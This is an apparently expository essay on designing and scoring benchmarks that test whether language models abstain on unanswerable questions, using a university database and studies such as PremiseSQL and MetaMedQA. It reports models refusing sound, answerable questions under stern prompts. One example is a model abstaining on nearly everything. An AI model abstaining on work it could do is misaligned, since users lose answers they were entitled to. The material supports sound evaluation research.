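The rules alone left accuracy on the 99 answerable questions unchanged at about 50%, so permission to decline does not seem to have hurt performance there. Somewhat surprisingly, answerable examples helped more than unanswerable ones, possibly because they showed the model what an adequate match between a question and the schema looks like.

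The result for both kinds together calls for more caution, because the system picked the unanswerable examples for each test question from the other 79 test questions, choosing the most similar. GPT-4o had drafted all 80, and each shared its category with nine others, so a model may have learned to recognise the style of these questions. Examples written by someone else for a different database would be a fairer test. The examples also did little to improve detection in the category where two columns fit the question, and the rate there never rose above 30%.

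Examples can also do harm. In Sinha and McDonald's tests, a single unanswerable example made nearly all the models abstain more often on answerable questions. Benchmark builders should leave examples out if they want to measure how a model responds to plain instructions. If they do include examples, they should use the same ones for every item.

At the other end of the range, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) put models under heavy pressure to abstain in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They tested 2,079 questions about exam images and long documents, roughly half of which they had made unanswerable by altering the evidence or the question. Their standard prompt didn't mention abstention. In the other prompt, they warned that wrong answers could have extreme consequences and that the prompt's author would go to prison for them, and they told the model to answer only if it was "super confident"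 and otherwise to say "I Don't Know".

| Model | Material | Abstained on unanswerable: silent / pressure | Correct on answerable: silent / pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Images | 1.2% / 41.7% | 60.7% / 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | Images | 4.9% / 37.2% | 68.3% / 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Images | 4.0% / 18.2% | 50.0% / 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Documents | 17.0% / 71.2% | 67.3% / 64.6% |
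| GPT-5 | Documents | 2.0% / 53.5% | 62.9% / 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Documents | 3.6% / 37.9% | 58.2% / 59.8% |

This trade-off is much better than the one PremiseSQL's Explicit prompt produced, probably because the clause tells the model to abstain if it is unsure, without stating that the question is unanswerable. But the drop in accuracy on answerable questions understates the increase in false abstentions. Based on the published rates, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false abstentions on the documents rose from about 2% to 9%, while its accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. Most of the additional abstentions must therefore have replaced wrong answers. A user might welcome that, but a benchmark with a strict answerability label counts each of these abstentions as an error.

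Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models have signals of uncertainty which they suppress by default. That may be right, but their two prompts differ in both permission to abstain and threat, so simply allowing "I Don't Know" might have achieved much of the gain. In another condition that supports this, they used the silent prompt, asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, and counted any answer scored 3 or less as an abstention. On the documents, GPT-5 then abstained on 58.6% of the unanswerable questions and got 61.7% of the answerable ones right, both slightly better than with the threat. However, they chose the cut-off on the same data, which makes the result look better than it should, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the threat. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning abstention didn't help GPT-5 at all, as it abstained on only 0.6% of the unanswerable document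 questions.

Stern instructions can also make a model abstain far too often. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a small vision-language model, on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images in which every question already had an "Unanswerable" option. They then added an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if an object was missing or if the question was incoherent or needed outside knowledge, and never to guess. Correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1% because the model came close to always abstaining.

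The same instruction barely affected Qwen3.5-2B, whose correct abstentions on UNK-VQA rose from 12.6% to 16.4% while its accuracy stayed at 43%. On MM-UPD, a set of paired answerable and unanswerable image questions, the instruction raised the average share of pairs that LLaVA got fully right from 38.4% to 46.8%. A builder therefore can't tell from reading a prompt how strongly it will affect a given model, and has to test it on answerable questions too, preferably in matched pairs.

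### What each kind of prompt measures

A silent prompt, which doesn't mention that questions may be unanswerable, tests whether the model notices a gap on its own. This resembles ordinary use, where nobody warns the model about a missing column. But a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may have missed the gap, or noticed it and assumed it still had to answer. Reading the model's explanations, as the PremiseSQL judges did, helps somewhat to distinguish these cases.

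Adding a neutral clause to every item measures what a model can do when it knows it may abstain. This also resembles real use, because a company that builds a data agent can put such a clause in its standing instructions. None of the three PremiseSQL prompts is quite neutral. The Implicit prompt comes closest, but it mentions errors and requires the model to assess validity, which already encourages suspicion.

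Telling a model that the question is flawed measures its compliance. This is a reasonable stress test on sound questions, because users sometimes insist on things that are false, and the difference between Gemini's 94.1% and Qwen's 0.4% matters in practice. It is of little use on flawed questions, since a model that accepts whatever the prompt says will score well. The builder should publish these results separately from the rates of correct abstention.

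For a benchmark with one main score, the neutral clause is the best choice. A second run with a silent prompt is also worth doing, because the difference in scores shows how much a model depends on explicit permission to say that a question is unanswerable. If the difference is large, a developer can fix part of the problem by adding one sentence to the prompt, but that probably won't be enough for a model that also fails with the neutral clause.

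### A neutral prompt for the university database

A prompt of this kind might read:

> The tables below come from a university's database. Answer the question using only these tables and the notes that follow them. You may combine tables and calculate new values. The tables list every student, teacher, course and enrolment up to 30 September 2026. An empty cell means the university did not record the value. If the tables, the notes and the question determine the answer, give it. Otherwise, write "Cannot be determined" and state what is missing or unclear.

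The schema, tables, notes and question follow. The prompt describes both outcomes in similar words and attaches no penalty to either. It includes no information about how many questions have flaws and no field for a verdict on validity. A builder who mentions the consequences of a wrong answer should also mention those of an unnecessary abstention.

The instructions permit the model to combine and calculate so that it doesn't abstain on questions like the one about first names, where the table held only full names. The second paragraph of the instructions states that the tables are complete, so the model can treat an empty result as "nobody" rather than "not recorded". That statement must still be true after the builder alters the data. Deleting the credits column doesn't affect it, but deleting a student's row makes it false.

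The words "missing or unclear" cover underspecified questions without suggesting what the problem might be. The builder still has to decide whether a model may answer "List the students' email addresses" by giving both email columns, with labels. If the grading depends on that decision, the builder should state it in the prompt.

For the silent version, the builder replaces the last paragraph with "Give the answer" and changes nothing else, so any difference in the results comes from that change. A difference between Base and Implicit could have other causes.

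Any wording has some influence, and merely printing "Cannot be determined" makes that reply more likely. Small changes can matter too. When Hasanov and colleagues relabelled the "Unanswerable" option as "The image does not provide enough information", LLaVA's correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 46.1%, without any other instruction. It is therefore sensible to test two or three paraphrases, including one that puts the abstention first, and publish the range of results.

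### A clause that only some items carry

Even neutral wording gives the answer away if it appears only in the unanswerable items. This can happen when a builder deletes the credits column to make a matched pair and then writes the instructions for each item separately.

| Data | Question | Instruction | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits column present | How many credits is the Databases course worth? | Reply with a number. | The number |
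| Credits column deleted | How many credits is the Databases course worth? | Reply with a number, or "Cannot be determined" if the tables do not settle the answer. | Cannot be determined |

If only the unanswerable questions have "Cannot be determined" in their instructions, a one-line program that searches for that phrase can correctly label every question as answerable or unanswerable without opening a table. This mistake is easy to make because the answerable questions may come from an older benchmark with its own template, or a script may derive each item's reply format from its reference answer.

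A model can benefit from the cue without deliberately exploiting it. It is allowed to abstain only where abstaining is correct, so it has few chances to abstain wrongly. The PremiseSQL results show how large the distortion could be. A builder who used the Explicit prompt for the flawed questions and the Base prompt for the sound originals would report that the models recognised 93.1% of the flaws and wrote queries for 98.8% of the originals. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figures would be 96.8% and 99.2%. But that model missed more than two thirds of the flaws with Base alone and wrote almost no queries with Explicit alone.

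To catch this, the builder can take each item's complete prompt as the model will receive it, remove the question, schema, notes and data, and check that the remaining text is identical for all items. Where the reply format has to vary, because some questions ask for a number and others for a list of names, every format should offer abstention in the same words. An unanswerable item has no reference answer to take a format from, so it should get the format that a real answer would have needed. In a matched pair, the builder can copy the format from the answerable version.

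## Multiple-choice versions with a "cannot be determined" option

Open answers are awkward to grade because models can phrase the same answer differently. Asked how many credits a course is worth, they might reply "9", "nine credits", or a paragraph containing the number. In a multiple-choice version, the model picks one of several options and a program compares its choice with the key. To include unanswerable questions, the builder adds an abstain option, which says that the answer cannot be determined from the data.

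### Converting a question

Take the matched pair about the credits for the Databases course, with the credits column present in one version and deleted in the other. Suppose the course is worth 9 credits. Both versions can have the same five options:

| Option | How a system might arrive at it | Credits column present | Credits column deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Assuming the usual size of a course | Wrong | Wrong |
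| 9 | Looking up the right row, or guessing | Right | Wrong |
| 12 | Looking up the Advanced Databases course instead | Wrong | Wrong |
| 21 | Adding up both courses with "Databases" in their names | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cannot be determined from the data | Finding no value | Wrong | Right |

The builder can follow these steps:

1. Write the open question and settle its answer or its answerability label.
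2. Collect wrong values that a system could reach by a likely mistake.
3. Add the abstain option in the same words to every item, answerable or not.
4. Put the options in random order, and use the same order for both versions of a pair.
5. Check that no wrong option is right under another reasonable reading of the question.

An unanswerable question has no correct value on which to base the wrong options. If the question is paired with an answerable version, the builder can copy all the values from that version, including the correct one. That value is a tempting wrong option. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step and answered an unanswerable maths word problem used by Saadat and colleagues, it gave the answerable version's correct answer 77% of the time. Random choice among four values would give about 25%.

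When a question has no answerable version, the builder needs another source of wrong options. For "When did Professor Rossi retire?", the date of hire is an obvious choice, and dates from neighbouring rows can supply the rest. The builder can also use wrong answers that models give to the open question. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) used DiagnosisArena, a set of diagnostic cases whose wrong options come from the errors of reasoning models. It's best to take such errors from several models, since options based on one model's mistakes will be hardest for that model.

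In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) altered images or questions in ways that could make the questions unanswerable. Annotators who still thought a question answerable could choose the original answer, a baseline model's answer to the altered version, or a random answer to a question of the same type. They chose the model's answer for 43.6% of these questions and the original answer for 35.7%. The same three sources could supply wrong options for multiple-choice questions, but the annotators' choices suggest that some of those options might be correct.

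Underspecified questions need one option for each reading. For "What is Anna Bianchi's email address?", the options should include both her personal and her institutional address. If only one appears, the question is no longer ambiguous and becomes answerable.

### What the format gains and loses

The main advantage of multiple choice is exact grading. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho sent 8,469 multiple-choice requests to two models and got a valid option back every time, so nobody had to judge whether a hedged paragraph counted as an abstention.

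Listing a "cannot be determined" option reveals to every model that it may abstain. A multiple-choice test can't leave this unstated, because an unanswerable item has no correct choice without that option.

The options also help with answerable questions. A model that calculates 8.7 can choose 9 as the probable intended answer, and a model that guesses at random still has a one-in-five chance of being right. On DiagnosisArena, OpenAI's o1 model got 31.1% of cases right in the open format and 61.9% with options. A multiple-choice score therefore shouldn't be read as the share of questions a system could answer for a user.

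A bare letter also doesn't show why the model abstained. It may have failed to find the Courses table, when only the table's credits column was missing. Asking for a one-sentence explanation after the letter helps show the reason, but someone then has to grade the explanation.

### Two options that look alike

A none-of-the-above option means that the right answer exists but isn't listed. If the credits column gives an answer of 9 and the options are 6, 12, 15 and 21, "none of the above" is right. If the column is missing, "cannot be determined" is right. A simple test is to cover the options and ask whether the question still has an answer.

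To choose "none of the above" correctly, a model has to find the answer and compare it with the listed options, whereas to choose "cannot be determined" correctly, it has to establish that the data contain no answer.

Saadat and colleagues offered "I Don't Know/None of the above" as a single fifth choice. Their basic prompt told the model to choose it if a problem lacked information or was unclear. The answer key is still sound, because the merged option is correct only for the unanswerable problems, but a model's answer doesn't show why it chose that option. A model that makes an arithmetic slip and gets a result that isn't listed may pick the merged option, which looks like abstention. This makes one of their results hard to interpret. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.6% to 85.6% but lowered GPT-4o's from 97.7% to 87.9%, and GPT-4o chose the merged option more often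 on answerable problems. It may have abstained too readily, or it may have calculated values that weren't listed.

"None of the above" and "cannot be determined" overlap in meaning even when they are separate options. If the data contain no answer, no listed value is correct, so "none of the above" is literally true. A builder who offers both should define them in the instructions, for instance as "The data determine an answer, but it is not listed" and "The data do not determine an answer".

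For a question about a table, "cannot be determined from the data" is better wording than "I don't know", which describes the model rather than the data. A model that is bad at arithmetic can truthfully say "I don't know" about an answerable question. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, recommends different replies for a question that nobody could answer from a picture and for one that a more knowledgeable viewer might answer.

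### Results with separate options

Each question in MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical examination questions, has four medical answers and separate options for "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". "I don't know or cannot answer" is correct for 162 questions, including malformed questions and questions about an organ that doesn't exist.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran two current models on it in September 2026. Jev 1.13, from TypeSafe AI, outputs only probabilities for the options it receives. GPT-6 Sol is a general language model from OpenAI, which they ran with medium reasoning effort for the main comparison. In the prompt, they asked which option was correct and did not warn about unanswerable questions.

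| Questions where the right option is | Number | Jev 1.13 correct | GPT-6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four medical answers | 1,096 | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| None of the above | 115 | 53.9% (62) | 73.9% |
| I don't know or cannot answer | 162 | 10.5% (17) | 8.6% |

Both models could often tell when the right answer was missing from the list, but almost never said that a question had no answer. This failure isn't visible in GPT-6 Sol's overall accuracy of 82.7%. Without reasoning, the model chose "I don't know" for only 4.3% of the questions where that was the right answer.

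Jev was correct 17 of the 18 times it chose the option, so it wasn't choosing it carelessly. On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, it gave a medical answer 52 times, "none of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho count the 38 as failures. That follows the answer key, but "none of the above" is a defensible reply to a question about an organ that doesn't exist. Counting it as correct would raise Jev's result on these questions from 10% to 48%, which is still poor.

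Some of the malformed questions refer to pictures or other media that the models weren't given. A good doctor might be able to answer a few of these from the text alone, and nobody rechecked the key for this study, so some of the "unanswerable" labels may be wrong.

These models rarely chose the printed option, so it helped them less than one might expect. Warning them that some questions are unanswerable seems to matter much more. In earlier runs by the MetaMedQA team, GPT-4o correctly chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the questions with a plain prompt and for 44.4% to 51.8% with prompts that included such a warning. Nobody has published the same comparison for Jev or GPT-6 Sol, so it isn't clear how much a warning would help them.

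MetaMedQA mostly tests medical knowledge rather than the ability to read supplied data. PubMedQA, another benchmark in the same study, is closer to table questions because the model reads a research abstract without its conclusions and answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". Jev chose "maybe" for 15 of the 55 questions where the evidence was inconclusive, and GPT-6 Sol did so for about as many. Jev was right on about 85% of the questions with a clear "yes" or "no".

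### Choosing the least incorrect option

One explanation for results like these is that a model ranks the options and picks the best one without checking whether it is good enough. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* and tested it on models of that time. They used questions from MMLU, a broad examination benchmark, and MedMCQA, a medical one. For their main tests, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, so that guessing or a preference for a certain letter couldn't explain the results.

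They then changed those questions in several ways:

- They turned each option into a statement and asked whether it was true. On MMLU, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right statements but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97.2% and rejected 41.7%.
- They replaced the right option with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose it for about 60% of the questions, and LLaMA 3 70B for less than 25%.
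- They replaced the right option with meaningless characters and told the model that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so for about 60% of the questions and chose a wrong option for the rest.

The last two results are the most convincing. GPT-4o reliably chose the right answer when it was listed, but chose a wrong one on about 40% of the same questions when the right answer was missing. This happened with two different ways of declining, so the phrase "none of the above" can't fully explain it. The true-or-false results are weaker evidence, because a model that tends to answer "yes" would produce the same pattern without ranking anything.

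Wang and colleagues also retested the models on questions they had got wrong. When allowed to choose several options, the models included the right one for 79% to 94% of these questions, usually alongside wrong ones. When the researchers replaced a model's wrong choice with meaningless characters, the model found the right answer for 31% to 58% of the questions. The researchers take this as support for the hypothesis, but a model guessing among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time, so the lower results are very weak evidence.

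If the hypothesis is right, unanswerable table questions are hard for models. Even without the credits column, 9 seems a plausible number of credits, and a model that compares the options with each other may never check whether the table supports any of them.

### Which questions can take "none of the above"

Some failures to choose "none of the above" come from the questions rather than the models. A biology question in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus". If "none of the above" replaces it, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable answer because it is the previous stage of development. Similarly, if the right answer is removed from a medical question whose options are needle sizes of 18, 20, 22 and 24 gauge, the next size in the sequence is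 the natural choice.

They therefore set four conditions. The question must have one exact answer, it must test precise knowledge where an approximation won't do, the answer must be a verifiable fact, and the options must not form a sequence or scale. GPT-4o applied these conditions to MMLU, and people checked a sample of 200 questions. They agreed with GPT-4o on only 72.4% of the sample, so the boundary between suitable and unsuitable questions is rather uncertain. Tam and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.82, which must be a mistake because kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement.

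Even on the questions that passed, average accuracy across 28 models fell from 73.8% with the ordinary options to 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, and to 35.0% when it replaced the right one. DeepSeek-V3 did best on the last version, but its accuracy still fell from 90.8% to 65.7%.

Performance fell least in mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a maths problem calculates the answer first and then looks for it in the list, whereas a question on business ethics requires comparing the options with each other. Questions about tables should be more like maths problems in this respect, at least if the model runs a query before it reads the options. A benchmark builder could encourage that order by showing the options only after the model has given an open answer.

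The conditions are easy to apply to tables. A none-of-the-above option works for "How many credits is the Databases course worth?" but not for "Did grades in the Databases course rise slightly, moderately or sharply?", because if the builder removes the correct answer, "moderately", either of the other two is defensible. The abstain option avoids this problem because, if the grades are missing, the table supports no description of the trend, however similar the options are.

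The wording of the option also affects accuracy. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 47.6% of the time when the option was worded "None of the above" and 37.6% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found".

### Balancing the questions or the options

A builder can balance a multiple-choice benchmark by making half of the questions unanswerable or by making every option correct equally often, but these two goals conflict.

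Suppose each question has k options, including the abstain option, and a share u of the questions is unanswerable. The abstain option is right for a share u of all questions. If the right values are spread evenly over the other positions, each of those is right for a share

(1 − u) / (k − 1).

With five options and half of the questions unanswerable, the abstain option is correct 50% of the time and each of the others 12.5%. All five are equally likely to be correct only if the share of unanswerable questions, u, is 1/k, which is 20% for k = 5 options. The table shows how this affects scores, assuming that a model gets 80% of the answerable questions right when it attempts them.

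| Design | Always abstains | Always picks the same other option | Never abstains | Abstains at the right times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five options, 50% unanswerable | 50% | 12.5% | 40% | 90% |
| Five options, 20% unanswerable | 20% | 20% | 64% | 84% |
| Three options, 33% unanswerable | 33% | 33% | 53% | 87% |

Balancing the options lowers the score a model can get by always choosing the same one, but it also means that a model that never abstains loses only 20 points instead of 50. The loss is even smaller on MetaMedQA, where "I don't know or cannot answer" is right for only 12% of the questions.

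The three-option design is a compromise that gives a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the Databases course worth more than 8 credits?", the options "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". Each option can be correct for a third of the questions. The drawbacks are that a guess then succeeds a third of the time and that few questions about data are naturally yes-or-no.

For most benchmarks, making half the questions unanswerable is the better choice. The imbalance between options matters mainly when someone trains a model on the questions or publishes a single accuracy figure without separate scores or pair scores.

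The builder can still balance the letters. If the abstain option and the right value each appear equally often in all five positions, every letter is right 20% of the time, even though "Cannot be determined" is right for half of the questions. Preferring a certain letter then gives no advantage. "None of the listed values" can go anywhere in the list, unlike "None of the above", which makes no sense at the top.

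### One data agent in three formats

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, scored a data agent on the same 205 questions in three formats. The agent analysed files from BixBench, a benchmark of computational biology tasks such as comparing gene activity between groups of patients. It got 48.8% right with open answers, 55.1% when it chose from four values and the option "Insufficient information to answer the question", and 64.4% when it chose from the four values alone.

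The agent gave one open answer to each question without seeing the options. A second model, which saw neither the code nor the data, then matched that answer to an option. The agent's answers were the same in every format, so the differences between formats come from the matching and scoring.

Some of the rise from 48.8% to 55.1% came from near misses. For a question about how many patients had complete records, the agent counted 268 and the reference answer was 267. The open answer was wrong, but the other options were 39, 328 and 447, so the second model chose 267 and the agent got the point.

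The further rise to 64.4% does not measure how the agent handles uncertainty. Weidener and colleagues write that the format with the extra option tests whether a system recognises insufficient data, but their appendix lists the right answer to every question, and it is never "Insufficient information". Choosing that option was always wrong, so removing it could only help the agent's score.

The appendix also shows that the extra points came from questions for which the second model had chosen "Insufficient information", about a third of the total. Without that option, it picked the right value for slightly more than a quarter of them, about what random guessing among four values would achieve.

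In many of these cases, the agent hadn't abstained. For a question about how many molecules differed between patients and a control group, it answered 64, but the listed values were 0, 25, 49 and 175. The second model chose "Insufficient information", presumably using it as a none-of-the-above option because 64 wasn't listed. When it had to pick a value, it chose 49, which was the reference answer, so the agent got a point for a number it had never produced.

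At least one abstention looks reasonable. The question required an average across "all 5 trees" (diagrams of how species are related), but the task included more than five tree files and didn't specify which to use. In the listed run, the agent replied that the answer couldn't be determined and scored zero in all three formats.

The gap between the two multiple-choice scores can't measure whether an agent recognizes missing data when every question is supposed to have an answer. A perfect agent and an agent that always picks a listed value without noticing missing data would both have no gap. An agent that always abstains would have a gap of about 25 points, because it would have to guess once the option is removed and would sometimes be right.

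To measure how well an agent recognizes unanswerable questions, the builder has to include some and compare how often the agent abstains on them with how often it abstains on answerable ones. The agent should also choose the option itself. If a second model matches the agent's open answer to an option instead, it should choose "cannot be determined" only when the agent abstained, and a separate "not listed" option when the agent gave a value that isn't among the choices.

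Weidener and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice scores may partly measure aversion to risk when the format includes an abstain option. They treat the open score as the closest to real scientific work.

### Asking only whether the data are enough

A builder can also ask directly whether the information is sufficient, without asking for the answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho suggest doing this in a separate question, though they didn't test it. Exams for people already include such questions, such as the "data sufficiency" problems in the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools. The candidate usually sees a question and two statements, and decides whether the question can be answered from only the first statement, only the second, either one alone, both together but neither alone, or not even both together.

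For the university database, the question might be "How many credits has Anna Bianchi earned?", with the Students table and the passing grade supplied. The two pieces of information are the Enrolments table, which holds her grades, and the Courses table, which holds the credits. A query needs both tables, and together they are enough. If the builder deletes the credits column, the two tables together are no longer enough.

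This form avoids two of the difficulties above. The builder doesn't have to invent wrong values, and each of the five options can be correct for a fifth of the questions without treating "not enough" as a special case. It also separates recognising sufficient data from calculating correctly. But because the question specifies exactly what to check, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model would notice a missing column during another task.

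Davis notes that the SAT, the American college entrance test, once included data-sufficiency questions in its mathematics part but dropped them because coaching helped candidates too much. Training could similarly inflate models' scores. Tam and colleagues trained the small model LLaMA 3 8B on questions with a none-of-the-above option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong, so part of the improvement came from choosing the option more often. Training on data-sufficiency questions could have a similar effect, so it is worth also testing the same model on open questions about the same tables.

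## Scoring answers and abstentions together

A benchmark with open answers has to turn several kinds of success and failure into a score. Five outcomes are possible, the same five that Lee and colleagues distinguish. Suppose a system gets 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions about the university database, with these results:

| Response | 100 answerable questions | 100 unanswerable questions |
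|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 68 | impossible |
| Wrong answer | 17 | 30 (invented answers) |
| Abstention | 15 (false abstentions) | 70 (correct abstentions) |

An invented answer is any answer to an unanswerable question. *Twin Worlds* (2026), a study of reasoning from supplied evidence, uses the same five cells for its metrics.

The simplest scores are rates within a column. Here the system correctly answers 68% of the answerable questions and wrongly abstains on 15%. It correctly abstains on 70% of the unanswerable questions and invents answers to the other 30%. Users also care how often the answers they get are right, which here is 68 out of 115, or 59%. Unlike the column rates, this figure depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

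### What the single scores hide

Let r be the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains, t the share of answerable questions that it attempts, and a the share of answerable questions that it gets right. In the example, r = 0.70, t = 0.85 and a = 0.68. The table gives four common ways to combine them. The F1 formula assumes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

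| Score | Formula | Example | Always abstains | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (r + t) / 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | r + t − 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 for abstention | 2r / (2 + r − t) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 2ra / (r + a) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two scores contain the same information. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends them for evaluating models that grade other models, because neither score changes with the proportions of the two classes. But as defined here, they measure only the decision whether to answer, so a system that abstains exactly when it should and gets every answer wrong has a balanced accuracy of 1. Replacing *t* with *a* in balanced accuracy fixes this and gives the ordinary accuracy on a balanced test.

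F1 for abstention is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of abstentions that are correct) and recall. It doesn't count the questions that the system was right to attempt, so a system can get a respectable F1 while abstaining far too often. The detector of unanswerable questions in *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial exam questions, had a recall of 99.3% and an F1 of 78.6, but it wrongly flagged 53.3% of the answerable questions. The sample had roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so flagging every question would have given an F1 of about 67.

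F1 also depends on which response counts as positive. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents before answering, calculates a "balanced F1" with attempted answers as the positive class. Always answering then scores 0.67 and always abstaining scores 0, the reverse of their scores in the table. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), recall has a different denominator, which includes wrong answers as well as correct abstentions. If wrong answers to answerable questions count as missed abstentions, the example system's F1 falls from 0.76 to 0.69. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

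Hasanov and colleagues use the harmonic mean of r and a, which stays low if either rate is low. When a stern instruction made LLaVA abstain almost every time in their test, the model became nearly useless, but the plain average of the two rates rose from 35% to 50%. The harmonic mean fell from 35% to 11%. However, it treats both rates alike, so a reader can't tell from a low score whether a system answers too often or abstains too often.

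None of these scores distinguishes false abstentions where the model would have answered correctly from those where it would have answered wrongly. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts false abstentions only on questions that the same model answers correctly under reference conditions. This better measures how many right answers the user loses to the model's caution. However, each model is then scored on its own set of questions, which is small for a weak model because it answers few correctly.

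### A ranking that reverses

The results from PremiseSQL's Implicit setting, in which the prompt warned that questions might contain errors, show how much the choice of score matters. The table's first column gives the abstention score on flawed questions, and the second gives the share of sound original questions for which the model wrote a query. The averages and harmonic means are calculated from Lin and colleagues' published rates.

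| Model | Flawed: abstention score | Originals: query written | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.906 | 0.455 | 0.681 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.777 | 0.942 | 0.860 | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.706 | 0.995 | 0.851 | 0.826 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.389 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.554 |

DeepSeek V3.2 ranks first of the 16 models on the flawed questions alone, but fifteenth on the average of both columns, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini ranks fourth on the flawed questions and second on the average. DeepSeek withholds a query from more than half of the users with sound questions, which a benchmark with only flawed questions would not have measured.

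For the original questions with a reliable reference result, the 16 models wrote a query 90.2% of the time but a correct one only 65.2% of the time. If DeepSeek's and Gemini's queries were each correct 72% of the time, the average for all models, their combined scores would be 0.62 and 0.71. The gap shrinks, but Gemini stays ahead as long as the two models' queries are equally accurate and that accuracy is above 37%.

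Lin and colleagues defend the simpler measure, counting the queries a model writes, by arguing that it tracks correctness closely. The correlation across models between writing queries and getting them right was 0.95 under the Implicit prompt. It was only 0.43 under the Base prompt, because nearly every model wrote a query for nearly every question. Counting queries can therefore detect excessive abstention, but it can't replace checking the results when models rarely abstain.

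### Putting a price on wrong answers

So far, a wrong answer and a false abstention have cost the same. Lee and colleagues designed TrustSQL's reliability score for settings where a wrong answer does more harm. Each question earns:

- 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention
- 0 for a false abstention
- −c for a wrong or invented answer

The score is the average over all questions. The penalty c is the number of good responses needed to make up for one bad answer.

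Two systems that Lee and colleagues tested in 2024 show the penalty's effect. Both screened out infeasible questions before GPT-3.5 wrote the query, and the second also checked the finished query for errors. The test had 476 answerable and 476 unanswerable questions about flights. The counts below are derived from the published scores.

| Outcome | Screening only | Screening and error check | Always abstains |
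|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 376 | 43 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| False abstentions | 19 | 430 | 476 |
| Correct abstentions | 470 | 476 | 476 |
| Invented answers | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, c = 0 | 88.9% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| Score, c = 1 | 79.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Score, c = 4 | 52.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Score, c = 10 | −2.5% | 51.4% | 50.0% |

The first system earns 327 more points than the second but makes 84 more errors, so the two tie when the penalty per error, c, is 327/84, or about 3.9. Above that penalty, the second, more cautious system scores higher. The models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of systems where one earns more points and the other makes fewer errors.

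The winner at c = 10 answers only 9% of the answerable questions correctly. Almost all of its score comes from the unanswerable half of the test, and its 51.4% is 1.4 points above the score of a program that always abstains. A reader who saw only the 51.4% might think the system gets about half of each kind of question right. Lee and colleagues call a system with a score above zero deployable in terms of reliability, which would include the program that always abstains. Beating that program's score seems a more sensible minimum.

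That minimum depends on the mix of questions. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) used the same score on a set of questions about hospital records. Only 3% of the questions were unanswerable, so always abstaining scored 0.03. A GPT-4o agent scored 0.08 with a penalty of 1, −1.08 with a penalty of 4 and −3.02 with a penalty of 9, so it was only slightly better than always abstaining even at the lowest penalty.

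The penalty also determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)c on average. Abstaining earns nothing if the question is answerable, so answering pays only if

p ≥ c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 50% for c = 1, 80% for c = 4 and 90% for c = 9. If the question also has a chance ε of being unanswerable, abstaining earns ε on average, and the threshold rises to (c + ε)/(1 + c). A system can't apply this rule without the value of c, so a builder who scores with a penalty should state it in the prompt. Otherwise, the score partly measures whether the system's behavior happens to match the builder's priorities.

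Fixed weights are a simpler alternative. In their August 2026 study of agent memory, Tan and colleagues follow an earlier benchmark and weight accuracy on answerable questions at 0.7 and acceptable responses to unanswerable ones at 0.3. On one of their datasets, they compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with no memory to the same model with a written hint about handling unanswerable questions.

| Set-up | Accuracy, answerable | Acceptable responses, unanswerable | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Equal weights |
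|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.3% | 65.3% | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Written hint | 51.2% | 87.0% | 61.9 | 69.1 |

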